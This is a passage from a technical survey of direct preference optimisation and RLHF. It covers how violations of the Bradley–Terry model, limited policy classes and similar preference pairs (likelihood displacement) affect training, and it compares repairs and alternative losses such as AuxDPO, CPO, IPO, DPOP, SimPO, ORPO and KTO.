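### How much loss the triangles cause

Wills and colleagues then bound the excess loss, which is the DPO loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor could reach if it were free to treat every pair separately. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward functions the model can express, and write $\Delta_r$ for $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$. Let $\bar r(x,y)$ be the average log-odds of $y$ against a randomly drawn alternative. Then

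$$
\inf_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\,\text{excess}(r)\;\le\;\frac18\,\inf_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_r-\Delta_{\bar r})^2\big]+\frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}.
$$

The term with $\frac18$ measures how closely the model can match the best set of scores. The triangle-curl term depends only on the annotators. The excess loss also has a lower bound of $\frac{c^2}{6}\mathcal{I}$ if all the true and predicted preference probabilities lie between $c$ and $1-c$, for some $c$ below one half.

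For the annotator with the clumsy finger, suppose the data draw A, B and C equally often. Three draws give three different responses with probability $2/9$, and the curl is zero otherwise, so $\mathcal{I}=2/9\approx0.22$. For a model that can express any scores, the upper bound is 0.0093. With $c=0.2$, the lower bound is 0.0015. Solving for the best scores directly gives an excess loss of about 0.0074. Those scores predict that annotators choose A over B and B over C 66 per cent of the time each, and A over C 80 per cent of the time. The true figure is 73 per cent for all three pairs.

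In the cycle, $\mathcal{I}=2$ and the smallest possible excess loss is 0.074, ten times as much. The scores that achieve this minimum are all equal, so DPO leaves the policy equal to the reference policy.

A larger network does not help with either example. Wills and colleagues prove that, for networks using ReLU, a standard activation function, the term with $\frac18$ shrinks towards zero as the network gets deeper and wider, provided the ideal scores vary smoothly. The triangle-curl term doesn't shrink, because a network of any size still gives each response one score. Their proof that a floor remains assumes that scores are clipped to a fixed range and that preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. In these two examples, the floor remains even without the clipping.

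The loss does not always matter in practice. With the clumsy annotator, the best scores still rank all three pairs correctly, so reward accuracy is unaffected, although the policy will overstate the advantage of A over C. In the cycle, any ranking gets at least one pair wrong. Wills and colleagues list an estimator of triangle-curl as future work, so developers cannot yet use the bounds to measure how far real annotators are from the Bradley–Terry model. A dataset with only one pair per prompt contains no triangles, so the labels for a prompt cannot reveal a violation.

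### What the fit recovers instead

If no scores reproduce the preferences exactly, minimising the logistic loss gives an approximate fit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this fit minimises the average KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by its frequency in the data. The predictions therefore depend on how often each pair is compared. If nearly all the clumsy annotator's comparisons are between A and C, the model predicts 73 per cent for A over C and 62 per cent for A over B. If the dataset never compares A with C directly, the model predicts the other two pairs correctly but gives 88 per cent for A over C.

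In a synthetic experiment, Pukdee and colleagues built two sets of preferences over 16 items, one that followed the Bradley–Terry model and one that didn't. The same scores were the best fit to both sets. The researchers trained a small network on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons. With more data, the learned scores approached the best fit in both cases, but for the second set that fit was a compromise, because no scores could reproduce the preferences exactly. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second.

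The paper also gives a condition that developers can consider when collecting data. If the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently given the prompt, from distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$ respectively, then the Bradley–Terry model holds automatically, with reward $\log\big(p_+(y\mid x)/p_-(y\mid x)\big)$. Creating each preferred response by editing a rejected one breaks that independence. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, but it doesn't prove a violation, since dependent pairs can still follow the model.

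DPO and two-stage RLHF remain equivalent here, although both assume an incorrect model of the annotators. Pukdee and colleagues studied reward learning, and fitting a reward model leads to the same compromise as DPO because both use the same loss. If the policy class is unrestricted, reinforcement learning against that reward model then ends at the policy that DPO would have found.

### Policies that cannot express the reward

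The next failure can occur even when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for a true reward $r^*$. Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues guarantees that some probability distribution has an implicit reward equivalent to $r^*$, but a given network may be unable to produce that distribution. The number of possible responses vastly exceeds the network's billions of parameters, so the implicit rewards it can express form a lower-dimensional surface inside the space of all rewards.

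*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* works out where on that surface DPO lands. Let $\mathcal{R}_\beta$ be the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express, and $n(x,y,y')$ the number of times the data compare $y$ with $y'$. With unlimited labels in those proportions, DPO finds

$$
\arg\min_{\hat r\in\mathcal{R}_\beta}\;\sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\sigma\big(\Delta_{r^*}\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(\Delta_{\hat r}\big)\Big),
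$$

where the divergence is between two biased coins, one with the true preference probability and one with the predicted probability. In other words, DPO projects the true reward onto the rewards that the policy can express, and the comparison counts decide the direction of the projection. If $r^*$ is on the surface, the projection returns it and the counts don't matter. If it isn't, a different mix of comparisons gives a different policy.

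This has the same form as the compromise in the last section, where no scores could fit the preferences. Here suitable scores exist, but the policy cannot represent them.

Two-stage RLHF avoids the projection if its reward model is accurate. It keeps the true reward and searches for the best policy that the network can produce. That policy's average reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so its objective value equals its average reward, and the best policy must match or exceed that value even after its own penalty is subtracted.

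DPO has no such guarantee. The paper's example has one prompt, three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter:

$$
\pi_\theta=\frac{1}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}+1}\,\big(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1\big).
$$

The reference policy, $\theta=0$, gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, for an average reward of 2. Raising $\theta$ makes $y_1$ more likely and lowering it makes $y_2$, the best response, more likely, so the policy cannot raise both probabilities together.

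The original analysis uses a large $\beta$, but $\beta=1$ is enough to show the effect. The implicit rewards are then $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0, up to a shared constant. The true reward gap between $y_1$ and $y_3$ is 1 and the policy's gap is $\theta$, so these labels alone give $\theta=1$. Between $y_1$ and $y_2$ the true gap is $-1$ and the policy's is $2\theta$, which gives $\theta=-0.5$. The labels for $y_2$ against $y_3$ alone give $\theta=-2$. No single value fits all three pairs, so the fitted $\theta$ depends on how many comparisons each pair has.

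| Training | $\theta$ | $\pi(y_1)$ | $\pi(y_2)$ | $\pi(y_3)$ | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, 98% of comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_3$, 1% for each other pair | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | $-0.43$ | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
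| DPO, only $y_2$ compared with $y_3$ | $-2.00$ | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| Two-stage RLHF with the true reward | $-1.00$ | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

When comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_3$ dominate, DPO correctly learns that $y_1$ is better than $y_3$. This policy can favor $y_1$ over $y_3$ only by raising $\theta$, which takes probability away from $y_2$. The average reward falls below that of the untrained policy, and $y_2$, the best response, becomes the least likely. This happens even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model and a reference policy that covers all three responses equally. DPO trained on only $y_2$ and $y_3$ gets a higher average reward than two-stage RLHF, but it moves further from the reference policy than the gain justifies.

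A policy with one parameter is much simpler than a language model, and the example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. The comparison also favors two-stage RLHF, because a reward model is a finite network too. If it cannot express $r^*$, fitting it also produces a weighted projection. The reward model still has an advantage, because a developer can choose it separately from the policy and it only has to produce a number for each response instead of a distribution over all responses.

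### AuxDPO

The same paper proposes a repair called AuxDPO. It starts from the observation that many different rewards lead two-stage RLHF to the same policy when the policy class is limited. A small change in the parameters can move the response probabilities only in certain directions, and a change in the reward that is uncorrelated with all of those directions has no effect on the best policy. For policies close to the reference policy, adding an offset $\delta(x,y)$ to the reward changes nothing if

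$$
\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0.
$$

The true reward can therefore be split into an implicit reward that the policy can express and an offset that the policy may ignore. DPO has to explain the labels with the implicit reward alone. AuxDPO adds a trainable offset for each response in the dataset, so the margin for a pair becomes

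$$
\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\delta(x,y_w)-\delta(x,y_l),
$$

and it adds a penalty to the loss that keeps the offsets close to the condition above. A dataset of $n$ pairs needs $2n$ extra numbers, which is few compared with the parameters of a language model. The offsets play no part in generating text after training.

In the three-response example, the condition requires $y_1$ and $y_2$ to have the same offset, while $y_3$ can have a different one. The offsets then cancel between $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the labels for that pair fix $\theta$ at $-0.5$. A suitable offset for $y_3$ fits the other two pairs. The model now fits all the labels exactly, so the comparison counts no longer matter, and the average reward rises to 2.20.

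That improves on the starting policy, but two-stage RLHF reaches 2.42 at the same $\beta$. AuxDPO matches it only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy near the reference policy, where the condition on the offsets is accurate. The theorem gives no guarantee at the usual $\beta$ of about 0.1.

The experiments are more encouraging than this limit suggests. They used three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, and two benchmarks, RewardBench 2, a set of preference pairs, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Half the tests used the benchmark's own data for training, with a fifth held out, and the other half used UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. AuxDPO ranked the better response higher more often than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model, training on UltraFeedback raised accuracy on RewardBench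 2 by 14 per cent over the starting model with DPO and by 32 per cent with AuxDPO. For Qwen3, accuracy fell by 8 per cent with DPO and rose by 18 per cent with AuxDPO.

Llama 3.1 8B was also tested on writing answers to the MMLU-Pro questions. It got 25.4 per cent right before this training. Training on UltraFeedback raised the score to 27.1 per cent with DPO and 39.3 per cent with AuxDPO, and training on MMLU-Pro raised it to 46.6 per cent with DPO and 52.0 per cent with AuxDPO. IPO and DPOP, two other modified versions of DPO, mostly scored between DPO and AuxDPO. IPO did better than AuxDPO in one of the ranking tests, with Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro.

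AuxDPO's gains over DPO were also large when only a few of the parameters could change, as one would expect if a limited policy class were the problem. The experiments show that AuxDPO beats DPO on small models, two of them from 2024. But they have no two-stage RLHF baseline, so they don't show whether AuxDPO does this by moving towards the policy that two-stage RLHF would find.

### When the best policy favours the rejected response

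Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make a more sweeping claim. They argue that the equivalence has a hidden condition even when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can express anything. Their starting point is the formula for the best policy. Dividing its probability for $y_w$ by its probability for $y_l$ and taking logarithms gives

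$$
\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}.
$$

The reward term is positive because annotators prefer $y_w$. But if the reference policy gives $y_l$ a much higher probability than $y_w$, the sum can still be negative, and the best policy then gives the rejected response more probability than the preferred one. Yang and colleagues state as a theorem that DPO and two-stage RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this happens for no pair in the dataset.

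The formula is right, and the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C includes such a case. At $\beta=5$, the best policy favours A over C, as the reference policy does, although annotators prefer C to A 88 per cent of the time.

DPO finds the same policy as two-stage RLHF here, because the policy's implicit rewards for C and A differ by exactly 2, which matches the annotators' preference rate of 88 per cent. Theorem 1 requires only that $\beta$ and the reference probabilities are positive, so it applies whichever response the policy favours.

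The proof by Yang and colleagues reaches the opposite answer because it leaves out some of the labels. They start at the best policy, make $y_w$ slightly more likely relative to $y_l$, and calculate that the DPO loss on the pair goes down. This is true for the records in which $y_w$ won, but in the example A wins 12 per cent of its comparisons with C, and the loss on those records goes up. At a margin of 2 the two effects balance. The calculation also does not use the condition on the reference policy, so if it were valid, it would show that DPO and two-stage RLHF disagree on every pair, including those where Yang and colleagues say they agree.

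The argument does apply when a pair has only one label, because the margin can then grow without limit. But this growth comes from a shortage of data and occurs whichever response the reference policy favours. A reward model trained on the same single label could also widen the gap between its scores for the two responses without limit.

In their appendices, Yang and colleagues accept most of this. They write that the algebraic substitution holds whichever response the best policy favours, and that two-stage RLHF would also favour the rejected response in these cases, because that is the optimal trade-off between reward and KL penalty. Their result therefore shows that a strong KL penalty can outweigh a preference in both methods, which does not refute the equivalence.

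A model may still be more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one, even when its DPO loss is falling and its reward accuracy is high. As Wills and colleagues point out, ranking a pair correctly means only that training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy.

### How common the problem is, and a constrained alternative

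Yang and colleagues report that, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (a 2024 model) with $\beta=0.1$, the best policy would favour the rejected response in 45.5 per cent of pairs. This figure needs care because the reward term in the formula averaged only 0.20, which is a reward gap of 0.02 at this $\beta$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would then choose the preferred response 50.5 per cent of the time. Either the labels are nearly random, or the rewards are on some other scale and dividing them by $\beta$ does not give the policy that DPO would learn.

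The log-ratio of the reference probabilities had a standard deviation of 46.7. These are probabilities of whole responses, and a long answer is far less probable than a short one because it has more tokens. With a spread that wide and a reward term that small, about half the pairs would probably be ranked wrongly, much as they would by chance. A good policy also probably doesn't need to give the better of two answers the higher probability every time, if the better one is longer.

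Their alternative, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the two-stage objective for making preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. After some approximation, this gives the DPO loss with an extra margin that each pair must clear:

$$
-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-m\big),\qquad m=\gamma\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big).
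$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the bonus and is not a discount factor. With $\gamma=0$ the loss is DPO again. For whole responses the formula needs rescaling before it can work as a margin, since a response with a log-probability of $-40$ has a reciprocal probability of about $2\times10^{17}$. CPO corresponds to a different objective, which favours the recorded winner more than the reward and the KL penalty alone would justify, so it does not restore an equivalence that DPO had lost. Favouring the winner this way may be undesirable on a pair that annotators split 51 to 49.

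CPO did somewhat better than DPO in practice. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with a baseline's, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 26.6 per cent after CPO and 25.1 per cent after DPO. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, the figures were 32.6 and 28.9 per cent.

The gap was much wider with a bad reference policy, which Yang and colleagues made deliberately by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the data. They then trained on the remaining pairs. With a newer judge, DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 per cent, and CPO's were 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 per cent. This is good evidence that a poor reference policy limits DPO and that a margin helps. It does not show a difference from two-stage RLHF, because the test compared CPO only with DPO, and the KL penalty in RLHF would keep the policy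 close to the same poor starting point.

The formula for the best policy suggests two simpler remedies that work for either method: a better reference policy or a smaller $\beta$. In the example with A, B and C, reducing $\beta$ from 5 to 1 makes C about three times as likely as A.

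## How training shifts response probabilities, and losses designed to correct it

The DPO loss for a pair depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Let $s=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be a response's log-probability under the policy and $g=s-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ its log-ratio, with subscripts $w$ and $l$ for the preferred and rejected responses. The loss is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(g_w-g_l)\big)$. If both log-ratios fall but $g_l$ falls more than $g_w$, the loss decreases even though both responses have become less likely.

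Take the pair from the training procedure, to which the reference policy gives log-probabilities of $-42$ and $-49$, with $\beta=0.1$.

| Policy | $s_w$ | $s_l$ | $g_w$ | $g_l$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | $-42$ | $-49$ | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| P | $-40$ | $-50$ | 2 | $-1$ | 0.55 |
| Q | $-45$ | $-55$ | $-3$ | $-6$ | 0.55 |
| R | $-62$ | $-92$ | $-20$ | $-43$ | 0.10 |

P and Q have the same loss, but P made the preferred response 7 times more likely than before, while Q made it 20 times less likely. R has the lowest loss, yet it made the preferred response almost 500 million times less likely. Probabilities sum to 1, so other responses must have gained what the two responses in the pair lost, but the record doesn't show which ones.

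If a policy had a separate logit for every response, training on one pair would always raise the probability of the preferred response, as it did for C in the three-response example. In a language model, however, all responses share the same parameters, so an update meant for two of them also affects the rest.

### Training on a single prompt

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. Several groups had already noticed this and attributed it to limited model capacity, the interaction of many training examples or tokens, or the earlier supervised fine-tuning.

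To test these explanations, Razin and colleagues used a minimal task in which a model must agree or disagree with a statement in one token. They fine-tuned three small models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives averages over ten such runs, including the largest fall during training.

| Model | Preference trained | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
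|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, another spelling of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, other spellings of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, other spellings of Sure |

"Other spellings" here means the same word with a leading space or different capitalization. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell enormously, but this was harmless because the model's answers still agreed with the statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer No to Never, it began to answer Yes. Razin and colleagues call such cases catastrophic. They saw similar results in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning, which undermines most of the earlier explanations.

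### Why similar responses cause it

A language model converts the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, and stores another vector $W_v$, the unembedding, for every token $v$. The token's logit is the inner product $\langle W_v,h\rangle$. For two one-token responses, DPO pushes $h$ in the direction $d=W_w-W_l$. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the preferred token's log-probability by

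$$
\eta\,\Big(\langle W_w,d\rangle-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x)\,\langle W_v,d\rangle\Big).
$$

The first term is the rise in the preferred token's logit, and the sum is the average rise over all tokens. The preferred token loses probability whenever its logit rises by less than the average.

Suppose the unembeddings of Yes, No and Never differ only in one coordinate, where their values are 2, $-1$ and $-2$, and the model starts with probabilities of 10, 85 and 5 per cent. Never is a more emphatic negative than No, so the direction from Never to No points towards Yes. Moving $h$ by one unit in that direction changes the probabilities to about 70, 30 and 0.6 per cent. The loss has fallen because No is now 46 times as likely as Never, up from 17 times, but Yes has become the most likely response.

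For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at each token matter too. Razin and colleagues summarise them in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the hidden embeddings along the two responses,

$$
\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2 .
$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly, and the theory predicts that the preferred one will then lose more probability. The researchers sorted UltraFeedback by this score and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. In all three models, the higher a group's scores, the more the log-probability of its preferred responses fell, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall.

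### Models that learned to refuse less

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, they sampled two responses from each model, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. They labelled refusals as preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred response when both were of the same kind. Yet on the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The drops were similar on held-out prompts.

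The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70 per cent of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another resembles training it to prefer "No" over "Never". The training lowered the probability of both refusals and raised the probability of compliance.

Razin and colleagues fixed this by keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, after which DPO raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but keeping more brought the drop back, so the filter has to discard at least 85 per cent of the pairs, which someone may have paid to label. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did.

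These results come from 2024 models and an unusually lopsided dataset. Because DPO had often improved general instruction following, Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is frequently benign in that setting. The risk is greatest when a developer trains an already well-behaved model on pairs of its own answers, since those tend to resemble each other.

### Work since 2025

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, reduced the weight on the rejected response instead of removing pairs. Their loss is

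$$
-\log\sigma\big(\beta g_w-\lambda\beta g_l\big),\qquad 0<\lambda<1 .
$$

Compared with one DPO update, one update under this loss raises the preferred response's log-probability by an amount proportional to $1-\lambda$ and to the inner product of the gradients of $s_w$ and $s_l$, averaged over pairs with a positive weight. If the inner product is positive, pushing the rejected response's probability down also lowers the preferred one's, and a weaker push lowers it less. The inner product was positive for 71.4 per cent of UltraFeedback test pairs with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The weaker push also leaves a smaller margin between the two responses, so the paper recommends keeping $\lambda$ close to 1.

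Papers from 2026 disagree about what causes displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to a lack of normalisation in the implicit reward, because training on a few responses cannot account for all the unseen ones. It finds the effect concentrated on outlier tokens and adds a regularising term that mostly corrects low-probability tokens. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with one based on an $f$-divergence, which generalises the KL divergence by averaging some function $f$ of the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference policy's responses. The usual definition requires $f$ to be convex, but this paper looks for nonconvex functions that resist displacement and still allow the DPO derivation to work.

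Researchers also disagree about whether to filter out similar pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs and introduces them through a curriculum, a planned order of training. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, its method, MixDPO, outperformed two losses designed to protect the preferred response. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps the similar pairs, but uses them only as comparison signals about an underlying objective, without applying the DPO loss to them directly. There is good evidence that similar pairs cause displacement, but these papers weaken the case for discarding them.

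### When one response always wins

The other problem concerns the KL penalty. Azar and colleagues described it in 2023 in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If annotators prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $p$, the best policy under the Bradley–Terry model satisfies

$$
\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}.
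$$

At $p=1$ the right-hand side is zero for every $\beta$, so the best policy never produces $y_l$, however strong the penalty. This holds even if the reference policy often produces $y_l$ and $y_l$ is only slightly worse. A pair with only one label also has $p=1$ in the data, even if other annotators would have disagreed.

Azar and colleagues traced this to the use of log-odds as rewards. As the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, they proposed a more general objective,

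$$
\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),
$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the dataset's responses and $\Psi$ is a function that never decreases. Choosing $\Psi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ gives the same best policy as DPO if the Bradley–Terry model holds, because the average log-odds of $y$ are then its reward minus a constant. That function grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. The alternative is the identity, $\Psi(p)=p$, which gives identity preference optimization (IPO) its name.

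### Deriving the IPO loss

With the identity, the reward of a response is its average probability of beating an alternative drawn from $\mu$. This is called the Borda count, and we can write it as $b(y)$. By the formula for the best policy,

$$
g^*(y)-g^*(y')=\frac{b(y)-b(y')}{\beta}.
$$

Borda counts lie between 0 and 1, so the difference in log-ratios can never exceed $1/\beta$. The derivation needs no Bradley–Terry assumption.

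To train a policy, we could minimise the average squared distance between $g(y)-g(y')$ and $\big(b(y)-b(y')\big)/\beta$, with both responses drawn independently from $\mu$. The Borda counts are unknown, but the labels can stand in for them. Let $I$ be 1 if $y$ won the comparison and 0 if $y'$ did. Then

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(g(y)-g(y'))\,I\big]=\mathbb{E}[g\,b]-\mathbb{E}\big[g\,(1-b)\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}[g\,b]-\mathbb{E}[g].
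$$

The average Borda count is one half, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. Therefore

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(g(y)-g(y'))(b(y)-b(y'))\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}[g\,b]-2\,\mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[b]=2\,\mathbb{E}[g\,b]-\mathbb{E}[g].
$$

Expanding the squares shows that replacing $b(y)-b(y')$ by $I$ changes only terms that don't involve the policy, so the two losses have the same minimiser.

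Each record also counts in both orders. With $\Delta=g_w-g_l$, the winner-first order has $I=1$ and the loser-first order has $I=0$. Averaging the two gives

$$
\tfrac12\Big[\big(\Delta-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2+\Delta^2\Big]=\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{4\beta^2}.
$$

Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss, $\big(g_w-g_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. The loss is now smallest at a finite gap of $1/(2\beta)$ and rises again if the policy overshoots. Some papers use a different convention for $\beta$. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) sets the target for $\beta(g_w-g_l)$ at 1, which makes the gap $1/\beta$, so $\beta$ must be doubled when converting to that convention and halved when converting back.

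For a prompt with only two responses, compared many times, these are the gaps that each loss aims for at $\beta=0.1$.

| Annotators who prefer $y_w$ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 88% | 20 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

IPO treats a 99 per cent preference almost the same as a unanimous one, which is an advantage for this purpose. But it doesn't prevent displacement, because a gap of 5 can come from log-ratios of 2 and $-3$ or of $-10$ and $-15$. Razin and colleagues saw the preferred token lose probability under IPO too.

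### Other losses

The table gives the loss for one record. Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a response, $q=e^{s/n}$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and $\lambda$, $\delta$, $m$ and $\alpha$ are constants the developer chooses.

| Loss | Formula | Uses $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(g_w-g_l)\big)$ | Yes | |
| IPO | $\big(g_w-g_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | Yes | Finite target |
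| DPOP | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(g_w-g_l-\lambda\max(0,-g_w))\big)$ | Yes | Penalty if the preferred response becomes less likely |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\,\delta-s_w+s_l)-\lambda s_*$ | No | Hinge loss plus fine-tuning on a good response |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta s_w/n_w-\beta s_l/n_l-m\big)$ | No | Average per token, with a target margin |
| ORPO | $-\log q_w-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\log\frac{q_w}{1-q_w}-\log\frac{q_l}{1-q_l}\big)$ | No | Joins fine-tuning and preferences |
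| KTO | Good: $\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta(g-z))\big)$; bad: $\lambda_U\big(1-\sigma(\beta(z-g))\big)$ | Yes | Labels on single responses |
| DPO with ties | Win: $-\log\sigma(u-\alpha)$; tie: $-\log\sigma(u-\alpha)-\log\sigma(-u-\alpha)$, where $u=\beta(g_w-g_l)$ | Yes | A third possible label |
| Contrastive preference learning | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(s_w-s_l)\big)$ | No | Preferences follow regret |

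DPOP (DPO-Positive), which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024 with their Smaug models, counters displacement by adding a penalty to the DPO loss when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference policy. With $\lambda=5$, the loss of policy P in the first table stays at 0.55, but the loss of Q rises to 1.46, above the reference policy's loss of 0.69.

SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) dates from about the same time as DPO. Its hinge term is zero once the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by $\delta$, so like IPO it has a finite target, but it doesn't penalise overshooting. In the final term, $s_*$ is the log-probability of a good response. According to Liu and colleagues, this response is either taken from the fine-tuning data or is the top-ranked of the fine-tuned model's own samples. The term keeps good text likely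 without a reference policy.

SimPO (simple preference optimization) scores a response by its average log-probability per token. A preferred response of 100 tokens with a log-probability of $-60$ is less likely overall than a rejected one of 40 tokens at $-40$, but it is more likely per token, with averages of $-0.6$ and $-1$. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the motive as making the reward rank responses the way the model's likelihood does when it generates text, which DPO often fails to do. With $\beta=2$, the rewards here differ by 0.8, and a target margin of $m=1$ would keep pushing them apart. (The original paper writes $\gamma$ for $m$.)

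Without the reference policy, $\beta$ no longer controls a KL penalty and only scales the reward. Useful values of $\beta$ are much larger than for DPO, and *SimPO* (2024) mentions that 10 works better in some settings. It also acknowledges in a footnote that DPO needs no more memory than SimPO if the developer stores the reference values beforehand.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) starts from a model without supervised fine-tuning and combines that step with preference learning. The first term of its loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response. The second compares the two responses' odds, $q/(1-q)$, instead of their probabilities. If $q_w=0.8$ and the logarithms must differ by 2, $q_l$ has to fall to 0.11 when the loss compares probabilities, but only to 0.35 when it compares odds. *ORPO* (2024) argues that the smaller reduction suits a model that is still learning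 the format, because a probability ratio would suppress the rejected response's tokens too much.

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) needs only responses marked good or bad, not pairs, so it can use data from a thumbs-up button in a chat application. The method borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO's reference point is $z$, an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference policy, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the good and bad responses respectively. A good response must have a log-ratio above $z$ to count as a gain, so lowering the probabilities of good and bad responses together doesn't help as it can in DPO. But KTO's value curve is flat at both ends, so responses that the policy gets badly wrong have little effect on training.

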